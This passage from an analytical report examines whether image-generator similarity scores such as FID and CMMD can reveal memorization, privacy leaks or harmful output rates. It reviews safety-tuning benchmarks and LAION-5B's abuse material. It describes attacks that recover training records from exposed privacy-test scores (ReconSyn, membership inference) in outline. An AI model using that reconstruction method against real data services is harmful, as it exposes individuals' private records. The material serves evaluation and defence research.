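The third step exposes copies. If a generated image sits almost exactly on a training image, the best fit shrinks its curve to a narrow spike, because a spike makes that one training image extremely likely. But the spike gives almost no probability to anything else, including the test images. A model that produces many copies therefore does badly in the fourth step. With d features, the score is

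FLD = −(100/d) × log(likelihood of the test images) − C

where the constant C makes a perfect generator score 0. Lower is better.

Jiralerspong and colleagues tested FLD on images from PFGM++, a strong CIFAR-10 generator. They gradually replaced these images with training images, and disguised the generated and training images with the same alterations, such as blurring or cropping. To detect copying, they measured the gap between FLD on the training images and FLD on the test images. This gap was the only measure they tried that detected copying under every alteration, though less clearly under large ones. The corresponding gap in FID was small and changed unsteadily.

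FLD ranked existing generators mostly as FID did. But the best generators also overfit the most, scoring better against their training images than against test images. On ImageNet, DiT-XL/2 had the lowest FLD, 1.98, and the widest gap, scoring 0.99 points better on training images. Jiralerspong and colleagues called such overfitting on CIFAR-10 benign because the test scores were also good.

The narrowest curves also point to individual copies. When the researchers ranked CIFAR-10 images this way, they found that every generator they examined had produced some near-copies. For PFGM++ and StyleGAN-XL, near-copies still appeared 1 per cent of the way down the ranking. Many showed the same car, which occurs several times in the training data.

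FLD penalizes poor fidelity most, then poor diversity, and copying least, unless every image is a copy. Jiralerspong and colleagues defend this order by arguing that a model that sometimes copies can still be useful. But that usefulness doesn't protect a patient whose medical scan is copied. A generator could leak a few scans and still have a better FLD than one that leaks none but produces slightly blurred images. Reporting memorization separately, as *M3-Score* does, at least prevents good image quality from offsetting it.

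### Distance as evidence of privacy

Companies that sell synthetic data also use similarity as evidence of privacy. A hospital, for example, may want to share a table of made-up patients that keeps the statistical patterns of its real records. The companies usually argue that the made-up records are safe if they are close to the real ones, but not too close. *Data Plagiarism Index* (2024) calls this a "Goldilocks" zone.

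Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, examined the tests that twelve such companies used. Five of the companies offered no formal privacy protection and relied on one or more of the following tests. Each uses a holdout set, made up of real records that the model did not train on:

- **Identical match share:** the share of synthetic records that exactly match a training record must be no higher than the share of holdout records that do.
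- **Distance to closest record (DCR):** the evaluator measures how far each synthetic record is from its nearest training record. The 5th percentile of these distances must be at least as large as the same figure for the holdout records.
- **Nearest neighbour distance ratio:** this works like DCR but divides the distance to the nearest training record by the distance to the second nearest.

Ganev and De Cristofaro constructed datasets that pass all three tests while plainly violating privacy. The simplest is an exact copy of the holdout set, which publishes half of the sensitive records. It still passes because its distances to the training records are the same as the holdout set's.

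A second dataset contains every outlier in the training data, changed imperceptibly, along with a huge number of copies of one harmless record. The outliers, the people with the most unusual records, are often the easiest to identify. The harmless copies account for almost all of the distances, and their 5th percentile does not depend on how close the few nearest records are.

They also showed that the tests themselves can leak data. Some companies let customers run the tests on any synthetic table and see the scores. An attacker can submit a table with and without a certain person's record. If the share of identical matches changes, that person was in the training data. In the experiments, this worked every time and took under a second. Three established attacks that don't use the scores performed anywhere from barely better than guessing to very well, depending on the generator.

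A longer attack, ReconSyn, reconstructs whole records without knowing them beforehand. It generates synthetic records, uses the test scores to work out how far a promising one is from the nearest real record, then changes one column at a time until the distance is zero. It recovered between 78 and 100 per cent of the training outliers across five kinds of generator and several datasets.

Much of that information came from the scores. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the generators alone revealed none of the outliers, but the search with the scores recovered 80 to 99 per cent of them. An organization that runs the tests privately and publishes a single table is not exposed to this attack. However, its tests can still pass when the table contains some individuals' records, as with the constructed datasets.

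Ganev and De Cristofaro recommend differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of random noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can change the probability of any result. The protection has to cover everything the organization releases. When the two researchers trained the generators with differential privacy but published exact test scores, the attack still worked through the scores.

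Later work supports the criticism of distance tests. Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, compared these tests with membership inference attacks, which try to establish whether a given record was in the training data. Neither the pass-or-fail result nor the underlying distance predicted how well the attacks would succeed. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) observes that people who measure privacy by record-level similarity rarely explain why. *Data Plagiarism Index* objects that these measures guarantee no protection against any attack, but finds them useful for studying how synthetic data relates to training data.

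### Scores without a definition of harm

FID, CMMD, MIND and ZID compare two populations and do not label individual outputs as harmful or harmless. Precision does mark each generated image as inside or outside the region of real images, and FLD can rank images by how closely they match a training image, but both measure resemblance rather than harm. A realistic picture of abuse may count as inside the region, and a near-copy may be either a harmless photograph of a car or someone's medical scan.

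The scores also do not depend on how an evaluator defines harm. Suppose 300 of 10,000 generated images contain nudity and four of those are sexual images of identifiable people. The harm rate is 3 per cent if all nudity counts as harmful and 0.04 per cent if only the four images do. Each similarity score is the same under both definitions, so an evaluator cannot calculate the harm rate from the score alone.

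## What harmful outputs do to the score

Harmful images count toward the averages used to calculate similarity scores, so a model's score will usually change if it starts producing them. The effect is easiest to calculate for a model that is otherwise perfect.

### A small harmful share

Suppose a model matches the reference set exactly until a share ε of its outputs becomes harmful. Take one direction in feature space, and let the reference have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 along it. The harmful images have a mean of δ and the same standard deviation. The model's mean then moves to εδ. Its variance grows by ε(1 − ε)δ², because the outputs now form two groups whose centres are δ apart. The Fréchet distance along this direction is

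FD = (εδ)² + (√(1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²) − 1)²

Let δ be 5, which is a large shift, since a standard Gaussian gives a value beyond ±5 only about once in 1.7 million draws. If 1 per cent of outputs are harmful, the mean moves by 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to the FD. The variance rises to 1.2475 and the standard deviation to 1.117, which adds another 0.0137, for a total of about 0.016. If 0.1 per cent are harmful, the total is about 0.00018, so reducing the share of harmful outputs to a tenth reduces their effect on the FD to roughly a ninetieth.

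The effect shrinks this fast because the formula squares both changes. The mean moves by εδ and, for small shares, the standard deviation moves by about εδ²/2, so the FD is close to ε²(δ² + δ⁴/4). Moving the harmful images to δ = 10 raises the effect of a 0.1 per cent share to only 0.0025.

The effect can be larger if the reference doesn't vary at all along the direction. Imagine a reference set of greyscale scans and a feature that responds only to colour. If all the harmful outputs have the same value δ on that feature, the model's variance there is ε(1 − ε)δ² and the reference's is 0. The covariance term is then the whole of that variance, and

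FD = ε²δ² + ε(1 − ε)δ² = εδ²

This is linear in ε.

| Harmful share | FD if the reference has standard deviation 1 | FD if the reference doesn't vary |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.00018 | 0.025 |

Even in the linear case, a 0.1 per cent share of harmful outputs adds only 0.025 to the score. If the reference varies a little along the direction, the increase falls between the two cases. With a reference standard deviation of 0.1 and harmful outputs still 5 units away, the same share adds about 0.008.

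### Foreign images in a real collection

The values in the table don't predict FID, because Inception features have 2,048 dimensions and their own scale. For example, a direction with twice the standard deviation contributes four times as much if δ is still five standard deviations. Lee, Kim and Lee (2022) give a rough idea of the real scale in *Demystifying Randomly Initialized Networks for Evaluating Generative Models*. They replaced a quarter, half and then three quarters of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs with pictures from other datasets, and the FID between the original and altered sets was 19.64, 50.14 and 89.63, respectively.

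Doubling the foreign share from 25 to 50 per cent multiplied FID by 2.6, and tripling it multiplied FID by 4.6. The formula above with δ = 5 gives the same two ratios, because at large shares the effect grows more slowly than the square of the share. If the formula, scaled to fit the measured 19.64, also held at small shares, foreign pictures would add about 0.09 to FID at 1 per cent and 0.001 at 0.1 per cent.

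That extrapolation reduces thousands of directions to one, so it could be very inaccurate. The FD is a convex function of the share, so it falls at least in proportion as the share falls, which gives a firmer upper limit. Scaling 19.64 down in proportion gives at most 0.79 at a share of 1 per cent and 0.08 at 0.1 per cent.

A harmful image that looks much like an ordinary photograph would have a smaller δ and less effect than the pictures in this test, which came from entirely different collections. The effect also depends on the extractor. In a second experiment, Lee, Kim and Lee replaced portraits in a set of 5,000, ten at a time, with flawed faces from StyleGAN2. Inception FID rose more for unrecognizable faces than for acceptable faces in odd colours. With four untrained networks as extractors, the odd colours had the larger effect.

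### The same calculation for MMD

For scores based on MMD, the quadratic rule is exact. Let a be the average similarity between two reference images, c the average between two harmful images, and b the average between one of each. Two random outputs of the model are both ordinary with probability (1 − ε)², both harmful with probability ε², and otherwise mixed. Putting these into the formula for squared MMD gives

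MMD² = a + [(1 − ε)²a + 2ε(1 − ε)b + ε²c] − 2[(1 − ε)a + εb] = ε²(a + c − 2b)

The last bracket, a + c − 2b, is the squared MMD between the reference and a set of only harmful images. When 1 per cent of the generated images are harmful, the score is one ten-thousandth of that value, and at 0.1 per cent it is one millionth. The result holds for any kernel and extractor, so it covers both KID and CMMD.

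CMMD is also bounded. Its Gaussian kernel lies between 0 and 1, so squared MMD can't exceed 2, and CMMD multiplies it by 1,000. A 1 per cent share of harmful images adds at most 0.2 to the CMMD of a perfect model, however extreme the images are, and a 0.1 per cent share adds at most 0.002. The CMMD values that Jayasumana and colleagues measured for the full and early-stopped versions of Muse differed by 0.23.

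### Models that already have other faults

For real generators, which are imperfect, the FD and squared MMD also contain a term proportional to ε. This term makes small shares of harmful outputs easier to notice, but it can be negative and so lower the score.

Suppose a model's harmless outputs have the same mean as the reference, 0, but a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. The FD is 0.1² = 0.01. Now let 1 per cent of outputs become harmful, with the same spread as the others but centred at 5. The model's mean rises to 0.05 and its standard deviation to 1.03. The FD falls by two thirds, to 0.0033, because the harmful outputs add variance that the harmless ones lacked.

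Generators with too little spread in their outputs are common because high guidance settings produce them. For these models, an increase in harmful outputs may not even worsen the score.

### Comparison with run-to-run variation

Whether an evaluator could notice effects of this size depends on how much the score varies by chance from run to run. Comparing two versions of one model mostly cancels sampling bias, but it doesn't cancel this random variation.

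*The FID Lottery* reports FIDs for retrained copies of one ImageNet generator. With guidance tuned for every run, the average FID was 7.42, and the standard deviation was 0.027 between sample sets from the same copy and 0.050 between copies. Without guidance, the average was 34.74, and the standard deviation was 0.137 between sample sets and 0.438 between copies. *Midpoint Generative Models* (2026) reports lower FIDs on CIFAR-10 of 2.27, 2.24 and 2.29 from three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

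The effect of 0.016 in the example with 1 per cent harmful outputs is smaller than any of these. The scaled-up estimate of 0.09 for entirely foreign pictures would be detectable with the guided generator but not with the unguided one. At 0.1 per cent, both estimates are too small to distinguish from noise. With a standard deviation of 0.02, detecting an effect of 0.00018 at two standard errors would take about 100,000 training runs with the harmful outputs and as many without. Detecting an effect of 0.001 would take about 3,200 of each.

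An evaluator can avoid most of the noise by generating 50,000 images once, replacing only the harmful ones, and comparing the two sets' scores. The sets share nearly all their images, so the difference between the scores is much more precise. But someone must already have found the harmful images to replace them, and counting those images gives the harm rate directly.

### Harmful outputs at a distance of zero

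More runs wouldn't reveal harmful outputs that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. For example, a single feature could be 0 for 99 per cent of outputs, +10 for 0.5 per cent and −10 for the other 0.5 per cent. Its mean is 0 and its variance is 0.01 × 10² = 1, so its FD to a standard Gaussian is exactly 0. Yet a standard Gaussian practically never produces values as extreme as ±10. If the outputs at ±10 are the harmful ones, the model gets a perfect score with a harm rate of 1 per cent.

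KID is also zero here, as it was for the coin and the Gaussian. A Gaussian-kernel MMD would detect the difference, though mainly because so many outputs are exactly 0.

The example also works without symmetry and with the harmless outputs spread out. If 99 per cent of outputs follow a bell curve with mean −0.05 and standard deviation 0.87, and the remaining 1 per cent are at 5, the overall mean is again 0 and the variance 1, up to rounding. This is a more plausible model, with ordinary outputs that are slightly too uniform and a harmful cluster on one side.

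Chen tried something similar with real image features. He replaced up to half of a sample of CIFAR-10 features with slightly altered copies of other features, then restored the sample's original mean and covariance. FID barely correlated with the share replaced, while ZID tracked it closely. The altered features simulated near-copies, not harmful outputs, and each set had only 200 items. But half a sample is far more than any share of harmful outputs that safety evaluators would hope to detect.

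Images can also come close to matching the mean and covariance, as Chen's optimized noise did. *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs* (2022) describes noise images with an FID of only 1.05 to ImageNet. Tiny changes to the pixels of real ImageNet photographs had the opposite effect, raising their FID to about 7,900. Both results required a deliberate attack on the score. If nobody has optimized a model against FID, the effect of its harmful outputs on the score is unlikely to cancel out completely, but the earlier example of a model with too little spread shows that it can partly cancel out without an attack.

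### A reference set that contains harm

So far, the reference set has been free of harmful material. If a share h of the reference is harmful, a model that matches it exactly also has a harm rate of h. Its FD is 0, the best possible score.

Suppose h is 1 per cent and the harmful images again lie at δ = 5. The FD is symmetric, so the earlier calculation applies with the two sets swapped. A model that perfectly reproduces the harmless part of the reference, and produces nothing harmful, gets an FD of 0.016. A model that produces harmful images at twice the reference rate, or 2 per cent, gets a better score of 0.013. The gap is too small to matter in most comparisons, but a developer who followed the score would favour the more harmful model.

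Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, prove a general version of this trade-off using total variation distance (TV) instead of the FD. They take an image generator's original behaviour as the reference. Any safety measure that lowers the average harm on a prompt from h to a target τ must move the distribution of images at least h − τ away from that reference in TV. By definition, TV is at least as large as the change in the probability of any event, including the event that the output is harmful.

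They propose changing outputs mainly for risky prompts, so that harmless ones keep their original results. In their measurements on COCO captions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an FID of 32.34 without any safety measure. Each of the 13 measures they compared made the score worse, raising it to between 32.46 and 48.89. These captions are harmless, so the increases mostly reflect changes to ordinary pictures, not the removal of harm itself. The smallest increase could be due to chance.

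### LAION-5B

Large image collections can contain seriously harmful material that their makers didn't intend to include. In 2022, the non-profit research organization LAION released LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion links to images on the public web, with accompanying text. Parts of it were used to train Stable Diffusion.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched the collection for child sexual abuse material by comparing digital fingerprints of the images with those of known material. He also used classifiers and nearest-neighbour searches to find further candidates. He found many hundreds of known images, as well as new ones that outside parties then verified. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that some of the images came from mainstream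 social media sites and that the researchers did not view any abuse content. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full collection would have such material unless they had taken extraordinary measures.

LAION withdrew the collection in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) puts the 1,008 live links that Thiel reported at 0.000017 per cent of the collection. LAION then compared its own fingerprints of the images with about 16 million from child protection organizations and Thiel's list. It found 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008, and believes most of the others are dead.

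LAION-5B is a training collection, not one of the usual reference sets. But Heusel and colleagues used the training set as the reference, and doing the same for a model trained on LAION-5B would have put abuse material in the reference.

The 1,008 images make up 0.000017 per cent of the collection, so a random sample of 50,000 images would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. A model that matched the collection perfectly and produced ten million images a day would make one or two such images daily, or around 600 a year. If it stopped making them, its FD in the example with δ = 5 would worsen by less than a billionth.

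The penalty becomes noticeable with a broader definition of harm. The stricter of LAION's two cleaned versions omits 3.044 per cent of the original samples to remove most sexual content. If an evaluator counted all the omitted samples as harmful, h would be about 3 per cent, and in the same example a model that produced no such samples would have an FD of 0.12, several times the run-to-run variation of a good generator.

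### Filtering the reference

Filtering harmful content out of the reference fixes the direction of the incentive but doesn't change the size of the effect. A model that exactly matches a harmless reference has a harm rate of zero, and models no longer lose points for leaving out what the filter removed. But against a clean reference, a 0.1 per cent harmful share still adds 0.00018 in the example, and harmful outputs can still compensate for a lack of spread.

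A perfectly clean reference is also hard to obtain. *LAION-5B* (2022) warned that automated filters were likely to miss some harmful images and would wrongly remove some harmless ones. LAION had used CLIP to filter out illegal content, but it labeled offensive images and left them in. After the clean-up, LAION concluded that current filters alone are not reliable enough to guarantee protection from abuse material, and recommended using lists of fingerprints of known abuse images.

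Such lists also have gaps. LAION's covered material known to its partners by July 2024, so unreported images could remain. LAION also matched exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone resizes or recompresses a picture. As a second safeguard, it used a classifier that rates how likely an image is to be unsafe. For the less strict of its two cleaned versions, LAION removed images rated above 0.95 if their text also looked suspicious. Its clean-up log records 92 suspected images rated below 0.95, although it elsewhere lists 0.95 as the lowest rating among the matches. The fingerprints caught these 92, but the classifier rule alone would have missed them.

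Filters remove harmless pictures too. The less strict version of the dataset leaves out about 65 million samples and the stricter one about 176 million, compared with 2,236 links to suspected abuse material. Much of this was intentional, because LAION also wanted to remove sexual content, and the large number of deletions prevents anyone from finding the illegal links by comparing versions. But any ordinary pictures that were deleted are now missing from the reference, so a model that produces similar pictures will score slightly worse.

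The choice of filter can also introduce a slant. Many collections use CLIP to keep only images that match their text. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites earlier work that gives hypothetical examples of racist or misogynist descriptions that would pass this filter and harmless ones that would fail.

Content filters cannot detect some harms. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children but showed nothing illegal. LAION could confirm only some of them but removed them all. It knew about these pictures only because an outside organization had identified them.

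Filtering the reference set, even perfectly, does not change the model. A model trained on unfiltered images can still produce what it learned from them, and a model can also combine things it learned separately. The Marshall Independent's *Study shows AI image-generators being trained on explicit photos of children* (2023) reports that, until Thiel's findings, anti-abuse researchers had thought some image generators produced abuse imagery only by combining things in this way. A harmful image produced this way has no counterpart in the training set or the reference set.

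Filtering the training data, by contrast, does change the model. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested removing all pictures of children and found that current methods give limited protection when a company keeps its model private, and none when anyone can download and retrain it. The filtering also made the models worse at generating ordinary pictures of children. Reference sets of everyday photographs such as COCO include many of those, so filtering could make a model's FID somewhat worse regardless of how much abuse material it could still produce.

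## FID in tests of safety-tuned image models

A text-to-image model has a separate distribution of outputs for every prompt. To compute its FID, evaluators pool the images from all the prompts in the test, so the score depends only on the average distribution

P(image) = Σ w(c) × P(image | c)

where c is a prompt, P(image | c) is the model's distribution for that prompt, and w(c) is the share of the test images that come from it. A prompt outside the test has a weight of zero, and nothing the model produces in response to it can change the score.

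Suppose two models behave identically on every COCO caption, but when someone asks for a sexual image of a named person, one always produces it and the other always produces a landscape. Their COCO FIDs would still be the same, apart from sampling variation. The harmful images never appear in the sample, so using more COCO captions, a better feature extractor or a different distance formula wouldn't reveal the difference.

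COCO's captions include almost no requests for harmful images. *SafeGuider* (2025) tested a prompt filter on about 2,000 of them. The filter flagged 0.15 per cent, or about three captions, which the paper counts as false alarms. Even if all three had requested harmful images and a model had produced them, only 0.15 per cent of its images would have been harmful. In the earlier example with δ = 5, that share would add about 0.0004 to the Fréchet distance.

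### FID as a check on ordinary quality

Researchers still have good reason to measure FID when they make image models safer, because a model that returns grey noise for every prompt never produces nudity but is useless. EraseDiff, which trains a model to forget a concept, comes close to this. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) gave it a safety score of 0.988 out of 1, higher than six of the ten other methods tested, but its quality score, derived from FID, was only 0.050, the lowest of all. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports an FID of 307.70 for an EraseDiff version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 37.35 for the original model.

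Safety papers usually report harm and ordinary quality separately. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists how the papers behind twelve safety methods measured quality. Eleven of the twelve report FID, nine use COCO, and eleven report the CLIP score, which rates how well each image matches its prompt.

Newer papers also measure harm separately from FID. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) measures harm with prompts meant to elicit nudity or other unsafe content, and calculates FID from 10,000 ordinary COCO prompts. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a nudity detector for harm and 3,000 COCO captions for FID. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025) treats "unsafe content reduction" and "benign content preservation" as separate goals, and uses FID to measure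 the second. *SafeRoPE* (2026) takes a low FID as confirmation that the model kept its general abilities after a concept was removed.

None of the safety papers named in this section infers a low harm rate from a low FID. They are all research papers, though, so they don't show whether companies make that inference in their own documents.

Researchers also disagree about how well FID measures quality. *SafeDiffusion-R1* reports a worse FID for its own models than for most alternatives and attributes this to training them on generated images. It treats FID as a sign that the distribution has shifted, not as a direct measure of how good the images look. *Erasing with Precision* (2025) considers FID inappropriate for judging fidelity and uses CMMD instead.

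FID on COCO also reveals little about what a safety method has removed. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) removed nudity, churches and the style of Van Gogh in separate versions of the same model. With 10,000 images, the original model had an FID of 21.32, and the three altered versions had 21.70, 22.17 and 22.39. A reader could not tell from these scores alone which concept each version had lost.

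With 480 images, the original model's FID was 115.27 and the version without nudity scored 108.99. The small test suggested removing nudity had improved ordinary pictures, while the larger one suggested it had made them very slightly worse. Safety papers have no standard sample size. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses 10,000 or 30,000 images, and other papers use 3,000 or 1,000. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 37.35 in *SafeDiffusion-R1* with about 3,000 prompts, and 17.23 in the test by Yousaf and colleagues with 10,000 images.

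### The original model as the reference

Some researchers compare a safety-tuned model's images with the original model's images instead of with real photographs. *TRCE* (2025) does this with COCO prompts, and *SafeText* (Hu, Jiang and Gong, 2025) does it with three sets of harmless prompts. FID then measures how much the tuning has changed ordinary pictures. The original model would get the best possible score, since its images come from the same distribution as the reference, but it can still produce everything the researchers wanted to remove.

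The choice of harmless prompts also affects the result. Hu and colleagues compared seven safety methods, including their own. One of them, AdvUnlearn, had the third-best FID on COCO prompts (48.6) but the worst on harmless prompts from Civitai (84.3), a website where people share prompts for image generators. A model can therefore appear almost undamaged on captions of everyday photographs but change much more on the prompts its users type. Each test used only 1,000 prompts, so sampling error inflates the scores, but the difference in AdvUnlearn's ranking is large.

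### The SPOT experiment

Lee and colleagues measured FID and harm for many methods in *SPOT*, which also contains the proof that reducing harm requires moving away from the original model's behaviour. Their own safety method, also called SPOT, leaves the image generator unchanged and edits risky prompts. A language model proposes new wordings and picks one that appears safe and stays close to the original prompt. The generator then draws the picture, and another model checks it. If the picture fails, SPOT tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

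The FIDs mentioned earlier for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without 13 safety methods, come from this experiment. The researchers computed them against real photographs, using 3,000 COCO captions. To measure harm, they used three collections of prompts likely to produce inappropriate images (CoProV2, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion) and reported the share of images that two automatic detectors flagged as inappropriate. Such detectors make mistakes, but the researchers used the same two for every method.

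| Safety method | FID on COCO | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.34 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| SPOT | 32.46 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| VALOR | 32.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| LatentGuard | 33.59 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| POSI | 34.26 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| ESD-u | 34.41 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| SLD | 36.29 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| IPR | 37.78 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
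| SAFREE | 37.87 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GuardT2I | 38.71 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| AlignGuard | 38.82 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| UCE | 46.12 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| PromptGuard | 46.39 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| PNO | 48.89 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The unprotected model had the best FID and the highest share of inappropriate images on all three collections, while the model with the second-best FID had the lowest share. Their FIDs differed by only 0.12, but the unprotected model produced about 13 times as many inappropriate images as the other on CoProV2 and Unsafe Diffusion.

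The FIDs are so close because SPOT left 97.7 per cent of the COCO captions unchanged. Minor technical choices changed FID by more than the 0.12 gap. In SPOT's safety checks, a model answers A for safe or B for unsafe, and when Lee and colleagues swapped the two letters, FID rose from 32.46 to 32.87. When they changed the software that measures prompt similarity, FID fell to 32.30 with one alternative and 32.17 with another, both better than the unprotected model's score.

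The researchers found similar results on two other image generators. With SPOT, FID on Stable Diffusion 2.1 went from 32.78 to 32.85, while the share of inappropriate images on CoProV2 fell from 0.51 to 0.05. On the larger SDXL, FID went from 32.36 to 32.45 and the share of inappropriate images fell from 0.49 to 0.03.

These pairs refute any general rule that a low COCO FID means a low harm rate. They also show why the harm rate must be measured on its own distribution of prompts. If 1 per cent of the requests to a service resembled the CoProV2 prompts, and the other requests never led to inappropriate images, about 0.51 per cent of the unprotected model's outputs would be inappropriate, compared with 0.04 per cent with SPOT. If such requests made up 10 per cent, both rates would be ten times as high, but the COCO FIDs would stay the same.

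### What fourteen models can show

Across all fourteen rows, the rank correlation between FID and the share of inappropriate images is 0.07 on Unsafe Diffusion, −0.06 on I2P and −0.10 on CoProV2. These near-zero correlations don't prove that FID and harm are unrelated.

With only 14 models, a correlation has to be above about 0.54 or below about −0.54 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The true correlation on Unsafe Diffusion could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.6 if these methods were a random sample of all safety methods, but Lee and colleagues chose them for comparison with their own. Leaving out just the unprotected model raises the correlation on Unsafe Diffusion from 0.07 to 0.34. The data are therefore evidence against a strong relationship but can't rule out a moderate one.

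Some of the FIDs aren't strictly comparable either. LatentGuard and GuardT2I check prompts before the generator runs, and they refused 13.5 and 32.9 per cent of the COCO captions respectively, mostly by mistake. Lee and colleagues computed FID only on images from the captions that passed. They point out that the refused captions aren't random, so the remaining images may differ from COCO as a whole.

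Sample size is also a problem, because GuardT2I's score comes from only about 2,000 images. A rough estimate from the two scores for the original model in *Differential Vector Erasure* is that reducing the sample from 3,000 images to 2,000 would add about 8 points to FID, or about 4 if only the generated set shrinks. This assumes that sampling error is inversely proportional to the number of images. GuardT2I's FID was 6.4 points worse than the unprotected model's, so the smaller sample may account for most of the difference.

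The relationship was clearer when Lee and colleagues used images from the unprotected model, rather than real photographs, as the reference. Across all three image generators, methods with a lower FID to that reference on harmless COCO prompts tended to remove less inappropriate content. The trend depends on how carefully a method limits its changes to risky prompts. SPOT, for example, greatly reduced harm while having little effect on the COCO images.

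### Pictures that no longer match their prompts

FID can also miss damage to the ordinary quality it is supposed to check. In the SPOT experiment, ESD-u's FID of 34.41 was only about two points worse than the unprotected model's, but its CLIP score fell from 33.42 to 27.21, the lowest of the fourteen. Its images as a group were still fairly close to COCO, but they matched their captions much less well.

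FID does not take into account which prompt each image came from, so a model that draws two vases when asked for three, and three when asked for two, can still get a good score.

Yousaf and colleagues tested for such errors with TIFA, a benchmark of about 4,000 prompts and more than 25,000 questions about the images they should produce. For a prompt about three golden retrievers, one question might be how many dogs the image shows. A model that can interpret images answers the questions, and the TIFA score is the percentage of correct answers. The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and nine safety-tuned versions of it, including their own, SAGE. They also measured how often prompts intended to produce unsafe images succeeded, averaged over five collections of prompts.

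| Safety method | FID | TIFA | Unsafe prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 15.93 | 75.4 | 1.2% |
| DES | 16.23 | 71.6 | 1.0% |
| None | 17.23 | 76.3 | 67.6% |
| RECE | 17.51 | 74.8 | 18.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.67 | 63.1 | 0.4% |
| STEREO | 21.69 | 69.9 | 2.5% |
| SLD | 21.85 | 73.9 | 59.8% |
| MACE | 24.87 | 62.6 | 7.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 32.31 | 60.7 | 35.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 33.40 | 60.1 | 38.1% |

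DES improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23 but lowered the TIFA score from 76.3 to 71.6, a relative drop of 6.2 per cent. On food prompts, accuracy fell from 84.1 to 71.1. This is a drop of 13.0 percentage points, or about 15 per cent of the original score, though Yousaf and colleagues call it a 13.0 per cent decrease. A developer who relied on FID would have concluded that DES made ordinary pictures slightly better. The CLIP score fell, but only from 26.5 to 25.5.

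Yousaf and colleagues trace the errors to the text encoder, which converts a prompt into numbers. DES retrains only the encoder, so that it represents unsafe prompts differently. After this training, the representations of harmless prompts lie closer together. Their average squared distance from the centre fell to 80 per cent of its original value, and to 68 per cent for food prompts. The image generator, which is unchanged, therefore receives less distinct inputs for different dishes. Accuracy dropped more for types of prompt that kept less of their spread, with a correlation of −0.86 between the two.

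That correlation doesn't prove that the loss of spread causes the errors, but SAGE provides more direct evidence. It adds one penalty to DES for losing spread and another for changing which prompts are close to each other. The first penalty alone raised TIFA from 71.6 to 74.5, the second alone raised it to 76.0, and both together raised it to 75.4. The FIDs of these three versions were 15.74, 15.99 and 15.93, so FID ranked them in the opposite order from TIFA. However, the differences in FID are small and could partly be due to chance.

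The model that answers TIFA's questions can misread a picture, and Yousaf and colleagues designed SAGE to do well on tests of this kind. DES had a similar result on another benchmark, GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right numbers and colours. DES's average score fell by 6.8 per cent.

In the same experiment, STEREO and SLD had nearly equal FIDs, 21.69 and 21.85, but unsafe prompts succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time with STEREO and 59.8 per cent with SLD. Over all ten models, though, the rank correlation between FID and the success rate of unsafe prompts was 0.41, so lower FIDs tended to go with less harm. Ten models are too few to distinguish this correlation from chance, and some of the methods also appear in the SPOT experiment. If the relationship is real, a likely reason is that some methods both damage ordinary pictures and fail to block unsafe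 ones, as Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP did here.

### Changes after a safety test

People often train an image model further on their own pictures, for example to give it a new style. Alam and colleagues tested whether safety tuning survives this training when the new pictures are harmless and unrelated to the content that the tuning removed. They measured FID and harm for eleven safety-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after the extra training.

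FID improved for all eleven models, by 0.8 to 217 points. The largest improvement was for EraseDiff, whose pictures had initially been the worst. No model's CLIP score fell. Yet many models lost a substantial part of their protection, while a few kept most of it. Alam and colleagues call this a "silent" failure because the usual quality scores do not detect it.

An improvement in FID is unsurprising, because the extra training is meant to make the model better at drawing ordinary pictures. But a company that tested its model for harm before release, and afterwards tracked only FID and the CLIP score, would have seen eleven updates that appeared successful. It would have had to repeat the harm tests after the update to find out which models had become less safe.

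## When closeness to a reference does limit harm

Some kinds of closeness to a reference limit harm, though the SPOT experiment showed that a low FID on harmless captions does not. These kinds compare probabilities instead of features, and their reference is a probability distribution, such as the outputs of a trusted model, instead of a folder of photographs. If the evaluator knows the harm rate h of that distribution, short proofs show that closeness to it caps the model's harm rate.

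### Bounds from TV, ratios and KL

If h is one in a million, a service that generates ten million images a day would produce about ten harmful ones even if it sampled from the reference itself.

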